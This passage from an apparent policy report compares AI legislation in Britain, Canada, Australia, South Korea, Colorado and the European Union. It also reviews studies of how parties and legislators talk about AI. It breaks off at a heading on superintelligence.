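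Labour's leaders therefore have a position on AI safety but no dedicated bill, and some of their MPs want a much stricter law. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain overregulates (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). However, Sunak had made AI safety a Conservative cause, and several Conservative parliamentarians back ControlAI. The Liberal Democrats promised a cross-sector framework for AI regulation in their 2024 manifesto, and Maynard has pressed ministers about the institute's lack of legal powers. Robert Jenrick of Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, told LBC that his party was "very worried" about AI, mostly because it could disrupt an economy based on services, but this remark does not yet amount to a position.

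### Canada's Bill C-27

Canada's Liberal industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Two of its three parts would have rewritten privacy law for businesses. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their precautions worked, publish a description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister could have ordered an outside audit or made a company stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent risk. Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

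AIDA was broader than the AI safety proposals in California, and its original text had no separate rules for frontier models. It also left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, which the government expected to take about two years after the bill passed. Members of Parliament therefore had to vote on heavy fines without knowing which companies might have to pay them.

Canada's House of Commons industry committee began hearing witnesses in September 2023. Many witnesses complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing AIDA. Others objected that the official enforcing it would work for the minister who promoted the AI industry, that it would not cover most of the government's own use of AI, and that it defined harm to include damage to individuals but not to groups or society. Some companies worried instead that the rules would be stricter than those in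 other countries.

Champagne offered a long list of amendments that November. They named seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used for hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for developers of general-purpose models. These changes brought the bill closer to an AI safety proposal and made it much clearer to members whom it covered. But the late rewrite supported the critics' complaint that AIDA had not been ready, and witnesses had to comment on a text that kept changing.

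The committee started voting on individual clauses in the spring of 2024. It took the privacy parts first and stalled over a proposed tribunal for privacy cases, so it never voted on AIDA's clauses. Combining AIDA with a privacy reform that had wider support had let the two advance together, but it also meant that a dispute about privacy could delay the AI rules.

The Liberals had won about 160 of the 338 seats in 2021 and relied for a majority on an agreement with the left-wing New Democrats, who ended it in September 2024. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which killed every unfinished bill. The lack of a Liberal majority limited the government's control over the committee, but the bill had already been before Parliament for two and a half years. A more complete first draft would probably have helped the bill at least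 as much as a few more seats.

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader, won the April 2025 election and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June, Solomon said that Canada would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and that he did not plan to bring back AIDA as a whole. Canada kept the non-statutory measures from the Trudeau years, which were a voluntary code for developers of generative AI and a safety institute. In September 2026, it also joined more than 20 countries in supporting a plan for global AI rules led by Norway and Finland. Hughes reports that Burnham had declined to sign the plan.

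### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Ed Husic, the industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, published a proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024. Developers and users of high-risk AI would have had to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, allow for human oversight, keep records and show that they complied. Companies could already follow a voluntary standard that contained nearly the same guardrails.

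The proposal defined high risk in two ways. One definition covered uses that could seriously affect people's rights, health or safety, such as screening job applicants. The other covered advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all the ways people might use or misuse them. European governments had fought a year earlier over whether to regulate models as well as their uses.

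Husic left open how to put the guardrails into law. The government could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework that those laws would refer to, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended a single act in November 2024, but Labor did not introduce a bill before the election in May 2025.

The proposal lost momentum when Labor was in its best position to enact it. Labor had won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house at that election. It had no majority in the Senate, but together with the Greens, who wanted stricter AI rules, it had 39 of the 76 votes, just enough to pass a bill.

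Husic had lost his place in the cabinet after the election because of a contest between Labor's factions that was unrelated to AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, put more weight on investment and productivity. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps, and to create new AI rules only as a last resort. From the back benches, Husic argued for an economy-wide AI act rather than separate responses to each harm.

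In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government sided with the Productivity Commission. It would rely on existing laws and regulators, and a new A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute would test models and advise on gaps. The commission was right that existing law already covers many uses of AI. An employer that discriminates against women breaks the law whether or not it uses software. But for the general-purpose models in Husic's second definition, this reasoning has the same weakness as Newsom's case against SB 1047, because laws about how people use AI don't require developers to test their models.

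The plan removed the new duties in the 2024 proposal, and with them any coverage, timetable or penalties, so it weakened the proposal on every dimension that applied. Labor had never turned the guardrails into a bill, so members did not have to defend the change in a vote.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

An earlier merged AI bill in South Korea passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but expired when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Civil society groups had attacked its principle that companies could release AI products first and face regulation later. Members of both main parties introduced new bills after the April 2024 election. President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats, and the centre-left Democratic Party held a majority.

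The Assembly's science committee combined 19 bills into one. South Korean committees often do this with bills on the same subject, and the merged bill replaces the originals as the committee's own proposal. Each party's sponsors can then claim some credit without having to vote for a rival's bill. The merged text left out the principle of releasing first and regulating later. It also lacked the list of banned uses that some civil society groups had wanted.

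South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Rival parties voted together for it despite a political crisis. President Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December, the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December, and it impeached the acting president the day after the AI vote.

Most of the act helps the industry. It provides for a national AI plan every three years and for government support for research, training data, data centres and small companies. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage its risks and ensure human oversight.

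Article 32 contains the duty closest to an AI safety proposal. It applies only to systems that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology and could widely affect people's lives, safety or rights. The government set these conditions by decree, and the computation threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The act does not require outside audits or approval before release.

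The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is tiny for a large company and a fiftieth of SB 53's maximum. The ministry can fine a developer that ignores Article 32 only if the developer then disobeys an order to comply. By the time the act took effect on 22 January 2026, the presidency had changed parties, passing to the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung. His government kept the law but did not rush to enforce it, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

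### Why a majority was not enough

Britain's government could pass bills on its own, while Canada's Liberals needed another party throughout and Australia's Labor needed the Greens in the Senate. AIDA stalled in committee in Canada, and the British and Australian governments never introduced their promised rules as bills. Opponents did not defeat the proposal in any of the three countries. A majority lets a government pass its bills, but also makes it hard for anyone else to force the government to introduce one. In California, Wiener could bring back a narrower bill the year after Newsom's veto. British backbenchers can introduce bills too, but Sobel had no realistic way to get his through the Commons without ministers' support.

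This gives individual ministers much influence over a new issue. Husic was the main advocate of the guardrails, and the proposal faded soon after he left the cabinet. In Canada, priorities shifted similarly when Solomon replaced Champagne, although the same party stayed in office. Governing parties also tend to speak more favourably of AI than opposition parties do. All three governments came to rely on AI for growth, while the benefits of a law remained uncertain. None of them faced a rival likely to win many seats by promising stricter rules for frontier models.

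In South Korea, the balance of power gave both parties a reason to agree. The Democrats could pass a bill alone, but the president or acting president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast. A merged bill avoided that risk. The bill's contents probably mattered more than the veto risk, because both parties wanted to support Korean AI companies and the safety duty placed very little burden on those companies. The bill combined AI rules with industrial support, which gave nearly every member something to vote for. Canada had combined its AI rules with privacy, which brought additional disputes.

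## Laws weakened before they applied in Colorado and the European Union, 2025 and 2026

South Korea passed its AI law and then promised companies at least a year without fines. Colorado and the European Union went further and rewrote their AI laws before the main requirements took effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much narrower one, and the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and dropped some of them.

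Colorado's law dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and the EU left its duties for frontier developers almost untouched, so neither change was mainly about catastrophic risk. But AI safety laws also take effect some time after they pass. New York's takes effect in January 2027, for example, and the Illinois audits start a year later.

### The gap before a law starts

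A legislature usually sets a law's start date months or years ahead, so that regulators can write detailed rules and companies can prepare. Until then nobody has to obey the law, and the legislature can amend or repeal it with an ordinary bill.

The delay between a law's passage and its application favours opponents. They can already predict what the law will cost, and companies can put a figure on it. The benefits have not yet appeared, so weakening the law takes away nothing that voters already have. Someone whom the law would have protected from an unfair rejection in 2027 cannot know this in 2025.

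Technical standards also tend to be late, so companies can fairly complain that they can't prepare for rules whose details nobody has written. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the EU fell behind on both the standards for high-risk systems and the appointment of national regulators. A law's supporters then have to choose between a delay and a chaotic start that might discredit the law.

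Postponement looks mild because every duty stays in the text. But it also prolongs the period in which opponents have these advantages.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored SB 24-205 in 2024. The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Starting on 1 February 2026, developers and the companies that used their systems ("deployers") would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The law did not require frontier developers to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

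Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, which left Colorado to act alone. The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. About six House Democrats and one Senate Democrat voted against it, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he expressed reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and said he feared it would hold back the industry. He asked companies and others to use the time before the start date to "fine tune" the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. A month later, Polis,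 Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint letter to address some of the concerns, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Polis avoided such an open break with his party's legislators by signing Colorado's bill, and he could still press for a weaker law. Companies had little reason to spend money on compliance while Polis wanted the duties changed.

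### The five-month postponement

Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in their 2025 regular session. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session in August, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Members of the 100-seat legislature introduced four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

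Consumer groups, unions and part of the technology industry reached a tentative deal on Sunday 24 August. The deal collapsed the next morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their systems discriminate, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Rodriguez blamed the large technology companies and rewrote his bill so that it only delayed the law until 30 June 2026. The House passed it by 48 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

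Democrats disagreed about the delay. Brianna Titone, a lead sponsor, took her name off the bill and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road". Michael Carter, whose competing bill had industry support, said legislators needed "breathing room".

The law's text survived the delay, and Business Law Today argued that the technology companies had not won, because the law was "still standing". But the delay also gave Polis time to convene a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended, and the group wrote a replacement for the law in meetings that were not fully public.

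### From preventing discrimination to giving notice

The group released its draft in March 2026. On 1 May, less than two weeks before the session ended, Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 26-189. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

The table compares the two laws and also draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) and McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

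| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No such duty, though other laws still ban discrimination |
| Assessing risks | Deployers run a risk programme, assess each system's impact and review it every year | No such duty |
| Telling the state | Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | No such duty |
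| Telling people about AI | Whenever a consumer deals with an AI system, and when one is used in an important decision | Only when a system materially influences an important decision |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of wrong data, and appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
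| Developers' documents for deployers | Include the risks of discrimination and material for impact assessments | Cover intended uses, training data, limitations and instructions |
| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The replacement helps people who suspect a mistake in their own case, but it is much less useful against discrimination, which usually shows up only across many cases. If a hiring tool rejects 60% of men and 75% of equally qualified women, a rejected woman can learn that the employer used the tool, correct her employment history and ask for a human review, but she can't see how the tool treated other applicants. The annual review in the 2024 law would probably have revealed the gap, and the employer would have had to report it.

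Companies also have less reason to look for such problems. Under the 2024 law, a company could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised framework for managing risk and had found and fixed the violation through testing, feedback or internal review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that the new law drops this defence. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A company that does not knowingly or repeatedly break the law can therefore wait for the state to find the problem.

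Rodriguez complained to a committee that the bill had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", according to Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. Adam Fox, whose consumer health group belonged to the working group, defended the bill as a compromise in which every side had made concessions. The governor's office called it a national model, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reported.

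### Why Colorado's Democrats gave way

Rodriguez blamed industry money and President Trump's opposition to state AI laws. He joked that the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing at the Capitol, but he gave no figures. The number of lobbyists partly supports his claim about industry money, although unions and consumer groups lobbied too.

A lawsuit also put pressure on legislators in the final weeks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the 2024 law violated the Constitution, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. The lawsuit can't explain what the bill contained, because the working group had published its draft before xAI sued, and the main later change made the bill slightly stricter by shortening the time for correcting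 violations from 90 days to 60. But the lawsuit probably explains some of the lopsided vote, since members who preferred the old law would have been defending one that the state had agreed not to enforce.

Polis's opposition is the more consistent explanation. He had objected since May 2024, before Trump's return to office, and he later supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Weiser opposed the moratorium. His office had complained in 2024 that Colorado's law had too few safeguards, but by 2025 he also wanted changes to it. Rodriguez therefore had few allies in the executive branch, which would have had to carry out the law.

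The replacement may have the same trouble. Weiser's department adopted detailed rules only on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the start date, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Under those rules, a company that refuses human review as too costly must support its decision with specific evidence. The US Chamber of Commerce had already asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. In its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber also complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. The state had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that such a promise isn't binding.

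### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, policing and border control, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act. Under the bill, the rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

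The Commission also proposed changes that had little to do with late standards. Companies would no longer have to make sure their staff understood AI. They also would not have to register a system used in a high-risk field if they decided its task was too narrow to be high-risk. The Commission described its amendments as technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment. It estimated that they could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from the change to staff training, but this estimate does not account for any losses to the public.

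Members of the European Parliament submitted amendments on 12 February 2026. Centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI, while progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and opposed most of the Commission's proposal (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*).

But both sides could accept a delay with fixed dates. The member states' governments adopted that position on 13 March, along with a simpler form of the registration requirement and a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament's two lead committees approved a similar text five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament's rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew.

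The full Parliament then adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to Parliament's announcement, the text also allowed lighter duties under the AI Act for products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. That part was much more controversial than the delay, but members had to vote on both together.

### The failed trilogue and the May deal

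Negotiations broke down in April over whether machinery and medical devices should follow only the safety laws for their own sectors. The European People's Party wanted this, with Germany's support, but several other governments and the centre-left refused, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which summarises press reports.

Germany's governing parties disagreed. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. The Social Democrats in the German parliament, his coalition partners, wrote to their colleagues in Brussels the day before the talks, urging them to resist. The main split was between these two parties, whereas in the 2023 dispute over general-purpose models it had been between ministers and members of the European Parliament. The parties may have split because exempting machinery would remove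 duties from an established German industry and protections from its workers.

With the August date approaching, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime, but medical devices stayed in it. The main changes were:

- **Delayed:** The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. Those for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Generative AI systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.
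- **Removed or narrowed:** AI in machinery needs to meet only the machinery rules, which must give equivalent protection. Fewer product features count as "safety components". Companies provide less information when they register a system that they have judged not to be high-risk, and mid-sized companies get some concessions that smaller ones already had.
- **Added:** The law bans "nudifier" systems, which create intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Developers can also process sensitive personal data to detect bias when strictly necessary.

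The nudifier ban followed a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the package, though the EU could have passed the ban separately.

Some of the delay's effects will be permanent. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company starts selling private employers a tool for screening job applicants in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet the rules from its first day. Now it is exempt until its design changes significantly.

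### The vote of 16 June

Parliament's two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament passed it two weeks later by 423 to 57, but 174 members abstained. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists the figures by political group.

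| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
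| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups on the right, which mostly wanted a weaker law, accounted for 135 of the abstentions. Piotr Müller, a Polish Conservative, said his group would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The two far-right groups made the same complaint. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, while opposition had risen by only 12. The most likely reason is that the May deal exempted machinery but gave up most of what Parliament had sought for other products.

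Abstaining also let the right show its dissatisfaction without endangering the delay, because the three centrist groups had enough votes to pass the deal by themselves. The Patriots took a greater risk by moving to reject the deal, and their motion failed by 468 votes to 135. If it had passed, the high-risk rules would probably have started that August, which the Patriots wanted even less than the deal.

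The Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, though both welcomed the nudifier ban. Most Greens still voted for the deal, while most of the Left voted against it. By June, the rules would have taken effect in seven weeks without standards if the deal had been rejected, and the Greens may have thought that worse than a delay.

National politics explains some of the other abstentions. French members cast 57 of the 174 abstentions, and Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reported that most French members of Renew and the Socialists abstained, unlike most of their groups. The Renew group had said that the text did not go far enough, which may explain why its French members abstained but is a less likely motive for the Socialists.

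The member states' governments adopted the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun.

### Why the rules for general-purpose models survived

The omnibus did not delay the duties of developers of general-purpose models, including the extra duties for the most capable models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

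Enforcement became somewhat more centralised. The Commission had proposed that its AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both, as with a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The governments wanted national regulators to keep some fields, such as policing and finance, but the final law kept the core of the proposal, so one office can examine both a model and the product through which most people use it.

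The early start date probably helped to protect these rules. By the time the Commission proposed the omnibus, developers had a finished code of practice to follow, so it was hard to argue that the rules were impossible to prepare for. But laws that already apply can still be reopened, as when the Commission's parallel omnibus on data proposed changes to the EU's main privacy law, which had applied since 2018.

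Industrial interests also differed, since exempting machinery would help thousands of European manufacturers, while the extra duties on frontier models fall mostly on American companies. The timing was bad for anyone who wanted to weaken those duties. In the weeks around the failed trilogue, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing about Mythos, a model the company had held back because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had signed the code and was already in regular contact with the AI Office about such risks.

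### Was the delay justified?

The case for a delay was strongest for small companies. They can't hire lawyers to interpret a vague duty as easily as large developers can, so they need a standard that tells them which tests to run. SME United, which represents smaller firms, asked for standards and guidance before the rules applied. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers, unions and civil society groups, broadly agreed. The Commission also admitted that compliance might cost more than it had estimated when it proposed the Act.

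In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the Commission should have finished the standards and guidance instead of reopening the law. It warns that companies can now treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. It also objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas AI in a factory may set the pace of work or monitor employees.

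EDRi is right that late standards justified only part of the package. They were a good reason to move the start date, but not to remove machinery from the regime permanently or reduce the information in the public register. For those changes, the Commission needed evidence that the duties' burdens outweighed their benefits, and it had not done an impact assessment. EDRi's argument about the delay itself is weaker, because by 2026 better planning could no longer have produced the missing standards in time.

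Some people who wanted a lighter law were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus mostly made cosmetic changes and delayed the rules. That criticism fits most of the high-risk rules, which will begin later but have not become much easier to meet. But it gives too little weight to the exemption for machinery and to the delay itself, because systems that go on sale during the delay will escape the rules.

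The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again. Companies would then have the same complaint as in 2025, and the Commission could propose another postponement. It has already consulted on a wider "fitness check" of EU digital law, which could lead to more amendments.

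## What party positions look like in speeches and public statements, 2023 to 2026

Legislatures vote on AI safety only occasionally, and often as part of a package. The European Parliament, for example, combined a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems with a ban on nudifier systems. Legislators talk about AI much more often, so researchers and journalists have used speeches and public statements to work out where parties stand. However, most of the statements they have counted are not about catastrophic risk.

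### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from floor debates in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. In parliaments with two chambers, it used only the lower house. The sample includes the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but not South Korea, the European Parliament or US state legislatures.

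To study what parties say about AI and work, researchers identified relevant speeches in two stages. They first used word lists in many languages to search for speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies. They kept the search broad because they could remove false matches later but could not recover missed speeches. It produced 19,411 speeches. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. It also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not tell the model which party the speaker belonged to, though some speeches probably revealed it.

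The researchers checked the model against 728 human codings. On 538 speeches read by the lead coder, the model agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work, differing on about 12. A second person coded another 190 speeches, chosen because they were difficult, and agreement fell to 85.8%. The model's labels for threat and opportunity matched the human codings about equally well in both tests. The model is accurate enough to compare groups of parties, but a few errors could change the result for a small group or a rare response.

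AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, while speeches on all other AI subjects combined grew from about 0.87% to 1.13%.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were what Chueri and Törnberg call enablement and investment, such as building infrastructure or helping companies adopt AI. Another 21.8% were regulation and restriction, 20.6% were training, and 2.3% were compensation for workers who lose out.

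The researchers also grouped parties from different countries into families with similar ideologies. The families raised the subject of AI and work about equally often but described it very differently. The percentages below cover speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | AI as a threat | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
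|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation |
| Greens | More often than as an opportunity | Less often than as a threat | Evenly split between regulation and investment |
| Social democrats | About as often as an opportunity | About as often as a threat | Investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Investment |

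Radical-right speakers mostly talked about national competitiveness, as the mainstream right did. This is surprising because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, and the speakers could have warned those workers about AI.

Social democrats were divided. Those who described AI as a threat generally wanted regulation, while those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. One of the study's examples is a 2026 Australian Labor Party speech calling for tighter limits on AI to protect jobs or creative work. The Labor government had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails a few months earlier.

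### Governing and opposition parties

Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties more often described it as a threat and favoured regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between party families.

Chueri and Törnberg suggest that governments speak well of AI because they are held responsible for the economy and have national AI strategies to defend. Britain fits this explanation, since Labour promised binding regulation in opposition but had not introduced an AI bill after more than two years in office.

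But the study doesn't show that taking office changes what a party says. The adjustment treats all parties in a family as alike, so it could miss differences between the parties that win elections and those that lose them. Following the same party before and after an election would be a better test. The British speeches in the sample could be used for this, because Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, in the middle of the period.

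### What a study of work shows about catastrophic risk

These results bear only indirectly on AI safety proposals. In Chueri and Törnberg's analysis of what speakers meant by a threat, 53.1% of the content was about lost jobs and income. Another 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, so a speaker who thought the country was adopting AI too slowly could count as describing a threat. The regulation speakers wanted was also mostly unrelated to frontier models. The largest share, 36.1%, was about protecting copyright, the media and creative work.

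A party could support all of this and still oppose safety tests for frontier models, or it could want both heavy investment in AI and strict tests for biological weapons risks. Most speeches about weapons or loss of control, if there were any, would be among the 14,094 that the model excluded because they weren't about work. The study is therefore better evidence of parties' general attitudes to AI than of how they would vote on a safety bill, though those attitudes may affect how they receive one.

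### Members of Congress

In June 2026 NOTUS published an analysis of what members of the US Congress had said about AI or proposed in bills. The reporter found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. The article's party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, but the missing member would barely change the percentages.

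Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

The reporter then emailed every member to ask whether the classification was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Communications staff for several Democrats called anxiously, saying "critical" was too simple, and the reporter moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that unless politicians dealt with the challenges of AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". In his reply to NOTUS, he also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "positive".

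Without those changes, nearly 70% of the Democrats would have been critical, almost the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. The requests suggest that many Democrats don't want to be known as opponents of AI, even when they have criticized it harshly. That caution may make them more comfortable with a transparency law than with a ban on releasing dangerous models.

The classification also combines very different subjects. Sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws and warning about privacy both counted as critical, while an article supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as positive. A senator who worries only about electricity bills and one who worries about losing control of AI could both count as critical, though they might vote differently on an audit requirement.

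Members interviewed by NOTUS remembered 2023 and 2024 as cooperative years, when the House task force produced its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that President Trump's hands-off approach had since set Congress back. But the parties already had different concerns in 2023. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* reported that Republicans in that year's hearings were far more likely than Democrats to bring up China and American competitiveness. The group represents the technology industry and has an interest in the outcome, but the pattern matches what Republicans told NOTUS three years later.

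### The European Parliament's stable story

ChatGPT made members of the European Parliament talk about AI more, but it seems to have had little effect on the kind of story they told about it. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland, and found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release in 2022, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Americans stressed defence, Singapore stressed the economy and its workforce, and the European Parliament stressed ethical governance.

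Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. These narratives changed little through the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the AI Act, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. Throughout, members believed that governments could control AI effectively and called for coordinated regulation.

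In the conference paper *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from 18 European Parliament documents and 25 German parliament documents. The most common type in both parliaments was a "story of control", which presents AI as causing problems that can be managed. The next most common were stories of improvement in the European Parliament and stories of decline in Germany. The results are preliminary, and 18 documents is a small sample for the European Parliament, which produces thousands.

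In those years, Parliament's position on general-purpose models changed much more than its narratives did. The belief that good rules can control AI fits both Article 28b and the narrower duties in the final Act, so a researcher who read only the narratives would have missed most of the changes that mattered for AI safety.

### Who mentions superintelligence or loss of control

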